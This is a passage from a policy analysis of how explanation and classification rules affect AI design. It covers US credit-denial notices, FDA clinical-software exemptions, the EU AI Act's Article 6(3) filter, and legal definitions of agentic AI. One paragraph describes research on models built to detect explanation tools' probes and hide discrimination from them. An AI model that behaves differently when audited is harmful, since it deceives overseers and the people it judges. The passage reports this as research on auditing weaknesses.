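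The constraint changes the model's predictions as well as its paperwork, and it makes them less accurate when the original pattern was real. Developers can sometimes avoid this by adding a separate variable for people who use little credit. Regulation B does not require the notice to say whether a factor was too high or too low, so lenders who adopt a constraint for the sake of the notice are doing more than the law requires.

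The need to explain decisions may also have slowed lenders' adoption of machine learning. *CFPB Releases Informal Guidance on Providing Adverse Action Notices*, the consultancy Treliant's summary of a 2020 CFPB blog post, says the agency thought uncertainty about the notices might be slowing adoption. Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for decades, but have been slower to use it to decide who gets a loan. The framework adds that banks do not widely use generative AI, or models that keep learning after release, for these decisions, because they doubt they can manage the risks.

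It is hard to say how much of this caution comes from the notices. Bank supervisors also expect a bank to understand its models and test whether they remain accurate when the economy changes. Simple models are also cheaper to maintain because the bank has to check the quality of fewer variables. FinRegLab finds that non-bank lenders, which face less supervision, are more likely to use thousands of variables. Both kinds of lender owe applicants the same notice, so this difference suggests that bank supervision or cost has more influence. The framework describes the experience of large banks and does not count how many chose each approach.

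A 2018 contest suggests that lenders can use a simpler model without losing much accuracy. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, asked entrants to build an opaque model of repayment on home-equity credit lines and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions don't need opaque models, and her team at Duke instead submitted an interpretable one that was about as accurate as the opaque models it had tried. But the contest dataset was small and tidy. A lender with millions of customers and access to their bank transactions may gain more from a complex model.

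### Explaining a complex model instead of simplifying it

A lender will simplify its model only if that costs less than the burden difference, which here is the extra cost of producing accurate reasons from a complex model. If a complex model would save a lender $2 million a year in bad loans and explaining it would cost $300,000 a year, the lender will build the complex model and pay for the explanations. As free software for calculating Shapley values improves, explanations cost less and lenders have less reason to simplify.

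Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that CFPB examiners looked at car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that the reasons in their credit denial notices were accurate. They told the lenders to test and validate their methods for choosing reasons, which lenders can do without removing any variables.

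Explanation tools deserve this role only if someone can check them. The CFPB warned in its 2022 circular that such explanations only approximate a model, and that validating them may be impossible for the least interpretable models. The warning applies to an early method in which lenders built a simpler model to imitate the original and took their reasons for denying credit from the imitation. FinRegLab says lenders should not use that method. Shapley values are different because, when a lender calculates them exactly, they account for the model's whole output, though only relative to a baseline that the lender chose.

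FinRegLab describes a practical test of the reasons given in a denial notice. The lender takes a rejected applicant whose notice lists late payments and replaces all the late-payment variables with values from a randomly chosen good applicant. It runs the model again and checks whether the estimated risk falls and late payments move down the list of reasons. It then repeats the test with reasons that were not in the notice, to see whether changing any of them would have helped more. The test can expose a bad method of choosing reasons, but passing it doesn't prove that the reasons were the best ones, because several variables may reflect the same underlying problem.

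FinRegLab used similar tests in earlier research with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Some tools reliably found the variables that mattered to a model's predictions for individual consumers, but others did not. Many of the tools based on Shapley values did well. These results support lenders who choose their tools carefully, but they also mean a lender could comply in good faith using a tool that gives the wrong reasons.

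In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues used several popular explanation methods on the same predictions, including some from a German credit dataset. The methods often disagreed about which variables were most important and sometimes about whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work, and many settled them by using whichever method they preferred. A lender whose methods disagree could likewise choose the one whose reasons cause it the least trouble.

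A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that hides its discrimination from the tools used to explain it. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) tested two such tools, which probe a model with artificial cases made by mixing the details of real people. The team built a model that could detect these artificial cases. It discriminated by race or sex when judging real people but used harmless variables for the artificial cases, so the tools often reported harmless reasons. Methods that work directly from a model's decision trees are less vulnerable to this trick. No one has shown that a lender has tried it, but an examiner who sees only the explanations would have trouble detecting it.

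These findings weaken the case for relying on explanation tools, but they do little to restore the incentive to build simple models. A lender faces pressure to simplify only if enforcement makes it likely to be caught and penalised for giving inaccurate reasons.

### American credit law after the 2025 withdrawals

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. This was the closest the agency came to saying that some models are too opaque to use. In a second circular, CFPB (2023), it said that in many circumstances lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of those reasons fitted (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

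The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group (NCLC, 2025). The agency said that it would issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require (Federal Register, 2025).

Lenders no longer have an explicit warning that a model's opacity is no excuse, but they still have to give specific reasons that accurately describe what they scored, and they still can't just tick the nearest box on a form. That duty comes from the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary, which the two circulars interpreted. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties.

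An April 2026 rule, which took effect on 21 July, changed Regulation B. Under it, the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists only these three changes. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the section on adverse action notices is unchanged. A lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn the rule.

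The rule may still make the notices less useful against discrimination. Suppose a lender gives many rejected applicants the same neutral-looking reason, and most of them belong to one ethnic group. That pattern could have supported a claim under the old Regulation B without proof of intent. An applicant would now need evidence that the lender meant to discriminate, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act or another law applies, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages.

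In a trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, telling lenders that complex algorithms do not excuse them from giving specific reasons. No known CFPB publication confirms this. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, and a new circular of this kind would seem inconsistent with the agency's policy on guidance. The most likely explanation is that Liput gave the old circular the wrong number and date. Either way, lenders owe applicants specific reasons.

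Enforcement is the weaker point, because the CFPB's retreat makes it less likely that anyone will notice when a lender gives false reasons for a denial. Such a lender still runs some risk, since state attorneys general and bank regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance law. Other federal agencies remain interested in AI lending. In November, PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that lenders' use of rent and employment records could lead to unfair lending. It also reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

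### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In the case that tested this right, a customer asked for that information after an Austrian mobile phone company refused them a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

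The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every step if it was too complicated to follow. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

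An American lender can name a factor without saying how it mattered, whereas a European company has to give some account of how it used the data. But the Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. A company can work that out for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running it again, as lenders do when they test their reasons. The ruling therefore raises the standard for explanations without giving companies much more reason to choose a simple model.

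### Clinical software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and the developer may need the agency's clearance before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
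2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion favours explainable software. A program that recommends a drug can qualify as non-device software if it shows the guideline, the patient's test results and the rule connecting them, but not if it gives no reasons. The first criterion limits this incentive, since a program that analyses heart traces is a device however clearly it explains its results.

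The FDA published its interpretation of the criteria in September 2022. For the fourth criterion, it recommended that developers describe the program's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it, the results of clinical tests and any missing information about the patient. A developer can write such a description for a neural network, so the FDA did not limit the exemption to interpretable models. The doctor might then know how the network was trained and how often it is right, but not why it recommended surgery for this patient. It is debatable whether a doctor with only that information can review the basis for the recommendation.

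The agency was strict about the third criterion. It said exempt software should offer a list of options rather than one specific answer, and that a program that gives a patient's risk of a particular disease would not qualify. Software for urgent decisions would not qualify either, since a doctor with a deteriorating patient has no time for review. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would be a device even if its formula were simple enough to fit on a card.

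This reading encouraged changes that had little to do with explanation. A company whose program named one treatment could make it list three without changing the model. The list might still help, because it leaves the doctor a choice, but if two of the options are obviously unsuitable, only the presentation has changed.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and removed some of that pressure. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Developers no longer have to add poor options to a list, and the doctor's ability to review the basis for a recommendation matters relatively more. A later FDA could reverse this policy, because it rests on the agency's discretion and did not change the statute.

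Developers of exempt clinical software do not have to register it. They decide for themselves whether a program meets the criteria for exemption, and the FDA may never learn that it exists. Researchers therefore cannot count how many developers chose a simpler model, how many wrote a better description of a complex one, and how many only reworded the output. The FDA's public lists of AI medical devices do not help, because they cover only products that went through review.

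## The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks

Like the American rule on clinical software, the EU AI Act lets developers exempt their own systems. Under the Act, they can exempt a system from the high-risk category, but they must write down their reasons and register it. This exemption, called the Article 6(3) filter, is meant for software that handles information for a decision without shaping the decision, such as a program that sorts documents into folders.

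### The steps a provider follows

A system that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, cannot use the filter. For the uses listed in Annex III, the current text of Article 6, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), takes the provider through five steps:

1. Check whether the system's intended purpose matches a use in Annex III. If it doesn't, the system needs no exemption.
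2. Check whether the system meets at least one of four conditions that limit its role in a decision.
3. Check whether the system profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk whichever conditions it meets.
4. Document the assessment before selling the system or putting it into service.
5. Register the system in an EU database.

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these steps by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and the final version was expected by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. As of early December, there was no report of its adoption.

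Some providers can stop at the first step. The credit-scoring entry in Annex III concerns people, so under the draft a program that assesses only companies' accounts is not high-risk. Providers of general-purpose systems have more uses to rule out than makers of single-purpose products. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

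At the fourth step, the provider writes a document describing the system's purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not count as profiling. No authority has to approve the document, though national authorities can ask to see it.

The European Commission treats a system that meets one of the conditions as posing no significant risk, even if some risk remains, so the provider does not have to estimate how much harm the system could do. The law uses a system's role in a decision as a proxy for that harm. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. An exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

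### What the four conditions allow

The draft guidelines give examples for each condition, some of them taken from the Act's preamble.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
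| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Pointing out anomalies in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from old grades and proposing a new grade |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

To count as "narrow" under the first condition, a task must be procedural, meaning that it changes how information is arranged or presented without judging its worth. A program that only ranks job applicants is narrow in the usual sense, but ranking people is not a procedural task.

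The second condition applies only after a person has finished the work and reached a result. The European Commission adds that the improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Software that finds an arithmetic error in a benefits decision could probably qualify if it points out the error to the official. If the software itself corrects the payment, it changes the claimant's economic position and seems to lose the exemption.

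The third condition gives software the most influence. A system can compare an official's decision with earlier ones and report that it looks unusual, which may lead the official to reverse it. But the official must have completed the original assessment first, and must then review the case, considering both the original evidence and the discrepancy. The system must also explain what differs, not just flag the decision.

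Under the fourth condition, a preparatory task must happen before the assessment starts, whereas a narrow procedural task can also happen during it. Whether a task counts as preparatory depends on how close its output comes to the final decision. A list of relevant laws is general background, but a recommendation about a particular claimant is part of the assessment.

### Sorting a visa file

Annex III covers AI systems that help authorities examine visa applications. The European Commission describes one that scans each file and converts the documents into searchable text. It then sorts them into fixed folders for identity documents, travel itineraries, supporting evidence and translations, and marks exact duplicates. Although this system falls under Annex III, it can qualify for the exemption because it performs only narrow procedural tasks.

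Suppose the developer adds a feature that labels each document "useful" or "less useful". An officer with 50 files to finish that day will probably read the "useful" documents first and may skip the rest. If the system labelled a letter from the applicant's employer "less useful", it may have influenced the refusal without recommending anything. With this feature, the system can no longer be exempt. It would also lose the exemption if it hid documents, suggested the officer's next step or assessed the applicant's credibility.

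The two versions could run on the same neural network. To put a letter in the "supporting evidence" folder, the system has to recognise the type of document, and to label it "less useful", it has to assess how much the letter matters. A developer can move the system from one category to the other by adding or removing a single output, so the redesign may take little engineering work. Lost sales are likely to be the greater cost, since an overworked visa office may want the labels more than the folders.

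An exempt system can still harm people. The Commission says that software that detects incomplete forms and flags them for return to the applicant could also qualify for the exemption. If it wrongly flags a complete form, the applicant may miss a deadline. This error is easier to notice and correct than a biased ranking, which is a reasonable argument for lighter duties.

### Profiling rules out the exemption

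The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using someone's age and height to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, but just recording those details is not necessarily profiling.

One of the European Commission's examples is software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The software is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters who conducted the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics. This is so even though the software appears to meet the third condition, since it compares past decisions, and even though the people it profiles are not the job applicants. A customs system that assesses shipments by their route, contents and payment method does not profile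 anyone, because it evaluates goods.

This rule denies the exemption to most software that scores people, however simple the model, so it gives lenders no reason to prefer an interpretable model.

### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Human review counts for much less under the EU filter than under the American exemption for clinical software. The European Commission reasons that adding a reviewer does not change what a system is for. Software that recommends which benefits claims to refuse still evaluates claimants, even if an official approves every refusal. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement removed a system from the high-risk category.

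Human involvement can still be evidence that one of the conditions applies. If officials assess every claim themselves and the software only indexes the documents beforehand, their work shows that the software's task is preparatory. The exemption depends on how little the software contributes to the judgement, and having a person sign off on its recommendations does not reduce that contribution.

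The filter therefore differs from proposals that favour systems with low autonomy. Osogami's limit on consecutive actions, for example, would not by itself qualify an agent for the exemption. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, one criterion is how far such systems act by themselves and whether a person can override them. But a provider cannot rely on that criterion to exempt a particular product.

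### Split systems and agents

A company might try to qualify for the exemption by splitting a high-risk product into small parts. Suppose one module extracts each applicant's work history from a CV, a second converts it into years of relevant experience, and a third sorts the resulting table. The company could describe each module as procedural, even though together they rank applicants.

The European Commission would assess the three modules as one system, because their joint output influences a decision about an individual. A module that would be exempt alone keeps its exemption in the combination only if it is separable and does not feed material into the decision. For example, a tool that converts CVs to a common file format could remain exempt if employers use it independently of any ranking software.

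The same approach applies to agentic systems, which carry out a series of linked actions. An agent might open a job application, look up the applicant's previous employers, summarise what it finds and draft a rejection. The early steps involve no decision, but the provider cannot treat them as separate tasks when claiming the exemption.

The draft guidelines are inconsistent about when agentic systems lose the exemption. One paragraph says they lose it when their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph could mean that any component of an agentic system loses it, whatever the purpose, and it cross-references a paragraph on an unrelated subject. The first reading makes more sense because it depends on what the system does. The second would penalise agentic design itself, giving a developer of document-sorting software a reason to use a fixed sequence of steps instead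 of an agent. The final guidelines could settle the question.

### What happens after a false exemption

Article 80 lets national market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale, challenge an exemption. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification using the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*. This gives providers a practical reason to follow the guidelines, even though the guidelines are not binding.

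If the system turns out to be high-risk, the authority requires the provider to bring it into compliance. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 80*, the authority must also inform the Commission and other member states if people use the system outside the authority's territory. A provider that does not correct the problem can face fines and provisional measures against its product.

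Article 99 allows fines against a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk duties. An authority would need evidence that the provider meant to avoid those duties, and a provider with a plausible written assessment could say it had made an honest mistake. British judges faced a similar difficulty when they had to decide what carmakers' exhaust software was for.

Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, and the European Union's 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000, about what compliance cost in the earlier worked example. That is a weak deterrent unless authorities catch most false claims to the exemption. The company would also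 lose sales if it had to withdraw the product while correcting it, which may deter it more than the fine.

### The dispute over self-classification

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such filter, so any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each wanted an exception. Access Now's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* summarises their versions. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have classed listed systems as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. A developer that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to respond.

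In September 2023 the consumer organisation BEUC and 117 other groups objected that companies subject to the law could decide for themselves whether it applied to them, according to BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). In the coalition's statement, published in Statewatch's *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights*, the groups predicted legal uncertainty, different interpretations in different countries, and authorities without the resources to check developers' assessments.

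DOT Europe (2023), a trade association for internet companies, asked legislators in October to treat profiling as high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on individuals. The final Act instead makes the filter unavailable to any system that profiles people.

The final Act replaced the broad tests of "accessory" output and "significant risk" with four more specific conditions, which partly addresses the complaint about uncertainty. It also dropped Parliament's proposal that companies notify an authority in advance. This spares the maker of a harmless document sorter a wait of up to three months, but nobody outside the company has to review an exemption before the product goes on sale. The register therefore became more important for finding doubtful cases.

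In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but authorities would not have had a list of companies to ask for them. Parliament and the Council both restored registration. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed this but objected that their versions did not require providers to list the countries where a system was on sale or the reason for its exemption. Amnesty argued that leaving out this information makes oversight harder without simplifying much, since providers already have it.

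The final amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, kept registration in the shorter form. In its preamble, the European Union calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers must still enter the system's intended purpose and the condition they rely on, but not a summary of their grounds. A rival or journalist who searches the database may therefore learn that a provider claims its recruitment tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. An authority can request the full assessment, but will probably do so only if something in the entry looks suspicious.

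Legislators postponed the Annex III duties to December 2027 partly because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The delay in setting up authorities gives some support to the coalition's warning about enforcement. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

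### How reliably people classify systems

Self-classification works only if honest providers can tell which category their systems belong to. In March 2023, appliedAI, the German group behind the later start-up study, published a classification of 106 AI systems used in ordinary business functions. The group judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, depending on how one resolves those cases.

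That study came before legislators had agreed on the filter, so it shows how hard the original list was to apply, not how well people apply the four conditions. The many examples in the draft guidelines should make some cases easier. But providers must also answer new questions under the filter, such as whether an output "materially" influences a decision. The answer can depend on how busy the reader is, so two careful providers could reach different conclusions about the same product.

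A provider has little reason to resolve such doubts against itself. If avoiding the duties would save €280,000, a company with an uncertain case will probably ask its lawyers to find an argument for the exemption. Its written assessment may be sincere and still lean in the company's favour. Across thousands of systems, this bias would produce too many exemptions, even if no provider deliberately relabelled its system.

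### Which designs the filter rewards

The filter mainly rewards developers for removing judgements about individuals from their products. A recruitment company can stop scoring applicants and instead sell a tool that organises their CVs. A public authority can use software to check finished decisions for inconsistencies instead of recommending new ones. Both are real changes to what the product does, and both leave the judgement to a person.

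The exemption's conditions only loosely match the traits favoured in the AI proposals. The exemption favours some narrow tools, but many single-purpose systems, such as credit scorers, cannot use it. It gives no advantage to interpretable models, and the draft's treatment of agents is unclear. It most closely matches tool AI, since an exempt system supplies material that a person has to interpret, but most tools that advise on individual cases are too influential to qualify.

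The Act's amended transition rules weaken the incentive for now. A high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the new duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union says a provider can keep selling further copies of the same model if at least one was lawfully on the market before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with CV-ranking software could therefore release it in 2027 and leave its design alone, which costs less than removing the ranking. This option will become less useful as the software ages, because a major update would make the duties apply.

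No one has measured how many developers have changed their designs to qualify for the exemption. The Act's requirement to document and register an exemption has been postponed, so providers do not yet have to create the records that a researcher would count. Colorado's 2024 AI law might have provided earlier evidence, because it exempted systems intended for a narrow procedural task, and some that detect patterns in past decisions, in almost the same words as the EU Act. But legislators postponed that law in August 2025, before any developer had to comply with it.

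The EU database will eventually show how many systems are claimed to meet each condition, but like the German start-up study, it will miss abandoned products and earlier designs. To find redesigns, researchers would need to start recording the features of products in Annex III areas before December 2027. They would have to test the software as well as read its description, because a provider that removed a ranking could submit the same entry as one that only stopped mentioning it.

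## Writing agency, autonomy and narrowness into law

The Article 6(3) filter depends on what a system contributes to a decision about a person. A law that favoured tools over agents would also need terms for how systems act. Suppose a company sells an email assistant in three versions, all on the same large language model. The drafting version writes replies on request, and the user sends them. The sending version also answers routine messages by itself, such as appointment confirmations. The negotiating version bargains with suppliers over a dozen messages and can accept any price below a limit the user sets. Most people would call the drafting version a tool and the negotiating version an agent, but a legislator has to define the difference in terms that courts can apply to future products.

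### What a definition has to do

A workable definition has to let a developer and an inspector reach the same answer from the same evidence. It also has to track risk, or developers will redesign their products without making anyone safer. And it has to still apply after a product changes, because companies may update AI software every few weeks. The 250-gram limit for drones is easy to check and still applies after most changes, but it is a poor guide to whether a drone might force an airport to close.

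The AI Act's general definition of an AI system does not sort systems this way. It covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidelines. It sets no minimum level and no level at which heavier duties begin, so all three email assistants fit the definition. This is reasonable because the definition only determines whether the Act applies. California law uses a similar phrase.

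"Autonomy" also has more than one meaning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, cites an influential definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. They say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. By that definition, a program that learns constantly but needs permission for every step could have much more autonomy than one that follows fixed rules unsupervised for a year. If a statute doesn't define the word, people may dispute which meaning applies.

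### Four ways to draw the line

The EU mostly classifies AI systems by the developer's stated purpose. This is fairly easy to determine, because an inspector can read the instructions and sales material without running the software. Stated purpose tracks risk well when the danger comes from the use, as in hiring. It works less well for agency, because a system can gain new abilities while its description stays the same. The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose.

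A definition based on a system's architecture might cover, for example, any program in which a model repeatedly chooses its own next step. Engineers can check for this in the code, but they can often get similar behaviour from a different architecture. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), argued that a durable definition should describe what a system does, because one tied to today's techniques may soon be obsolete.

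Measured capability is the closest proxy for the worst a system could do, and the Future of Life Institute bases its tiers on it. But test results depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer gets no credit for closely supervising a capable model.

The remaining option is to look at permissions in use, which are what the system can access and do without a person's approval. An inspector can check whether an assistant has access to a bank account or can send mail by itself. These permissions indicate how much damage a system could do before anyone intervenes. But they can change in seconds, sometimes because a customer changes a setting.

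### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang offer the most developed scheme based on permissions and supervision. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
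| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts but asks for advice and preferences, and the user may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

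They illustrate the levels with an agent that helps research a report on generative AI use in the United States. At Level 1, it suggests search terms while the user browses. At Level 3, it writes a research plan, revises it after the user comments, and asks which topics to explore further. At Level 5, it finds and analyses the data and delivers a finished report.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because the model, the tools and the user's request are the same at every level of autonomy. An agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy however capable it is, and a weak agent has high autonomy if it runs unattended. The three also separate autonomy from agency, which they say depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unattended.

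If autonomy is a design choice, a favoured category can influence it cheaply. A developer could move an agent from Level 5 to Level 3 by adding points at which it stops to consult the user, without retraining the model. The engineering would cost little, although customers might pay less for a slower product. The developer could reverse the change just as cheaply. One proposed remedy is a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue each certificate for a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. For example, giving an agent a tool that can edit a database would invalidate its certificate.

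The levels do not always match the risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider a Level 4 agent that can earn money as soon as its user clicks "approve" about as risky as a Level 5 agent that earns money alone. They make this point about AI companies' safety frameworks, but it applies equally to a law that gives lighter duties to any agent with an approval button. Drawing the line between Levels 3 and 4 would require more of the user than a click, but it would be harder to enforce because an inspector would have to judge whether the agent had really consulted anyone.

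### Is agency a matter of degree?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, break agency into four dimensions and rate each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. They adapt its levels from the scale for self-driving cars.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same rating as one with greater powers that has to work through people.
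- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly to goals that it generates itself.
- Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to every cognitive task that people can do.

They rate four systems this way:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
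| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings do not produce a single ranking. Adding them up would put the chatbot, with 10 points, above AlphaGo, with 7, although AlphaGo chooses its own moves and the chatbot waits for each prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add the ratings, which they assigned by judgement rather than testing. They also stress that a profile can change when a developer adds tools or memory to the same model. A regulator would therefore have to rate the product as sold and again after major updates.

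On this account, a system must pursue a goal and be able to affect its environment to count as an agent, and systems that meet this minimum can have more or less agency. Philosophers disagree about what else agency requires. Some hold that an agent must act on intentions that come from beliefs and desires, while others count spontaneous acts such as catching a falling object. A third group distinguishes a dog that eats because it is hungry from a person who can reflect on why they eat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require humanlike mental states, which suits a legal definition because an inspector can check how software behaves but not whether it has such states.

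A trait that comes in degrees can still have a legal threshold, as weight does for drones. Setting one for agency is harder because agency has several dimensions, and a legislator must decide which combinations count. Aguirre's tiers are based on the number of strong traits. A California bill took a stricter, all-or-nothing approach.

### California's attempt to define agentic AI

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 would have put a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" into California law. The June 2026 version covered only "stochastic" systems, whose outputs involve some randomness. A system also had to be able to pursue multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them, take actions such as running code or making purchases, and reach outside its own or its user's network or command environment. It is unclear whether sending an ordinary email would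 meet the last condition.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported the bill but objected to the definition. It pointed out that some agents already on sale are not stochastic, and that enforcers would have to work out how stochastic a system was. It also criticised the requirement for all three abilities, because experts describe agents as having such traits to varying degrees. Under that requirement, developers could have avoided the label by removing whichever ability customers valued least.

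The group's own wording has the opposite problem. It joined its conditions with "or", so a system could qualify just by using an external tool on a user's behalf, even if it only looks up the weather. Yet it also required "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would leave out a single powerful agent. That phrase resembles the OECD's usage in a February 2026 paper, which reserved "agentic AI" for systems that generally combine several agents and used "AI agent" for a single one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested referring to "one or more agents", which avoids this gap.

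The bill's amended text of 2 July, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), dropped "stochastic" and the list of three separate abilities. It covers a system that can pursue multistep or abstract goals by independently dividing or delegating the work, adjusts its behaviour based on results without waiting for the user, and can act in the world. The last of its examples of acting, "operating outside its own", seems to be missing a noun. The definition excludes a system that only responds to direct prompts and lacks access to a network or command shell.

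The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August instead of sending it to a vote. The bill's supporter said it would have been the first American law to define agentic AI. An Illinois bill on businesses that don't tell consumers they are dealing with a "chatbot or AI agent" has also failed, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

SB 1106 would only have required state agencies to include agentic AI in a risk analysis and an inventory, and would have imposed no duties on developers. Its definition could still have mattered later, because legislators reuse definitions. Eighteen months after California's definition of AI took effect, it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. A definition that is good enough for an inventory may be a poor basis for liability, because liability gives companies a reason to look for gaps.

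### The EU test for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act already has a test for generality. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition sets no threshold for how wide that range must be, so providers have to guess whether their models qualify. Providers of models that do qualify must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

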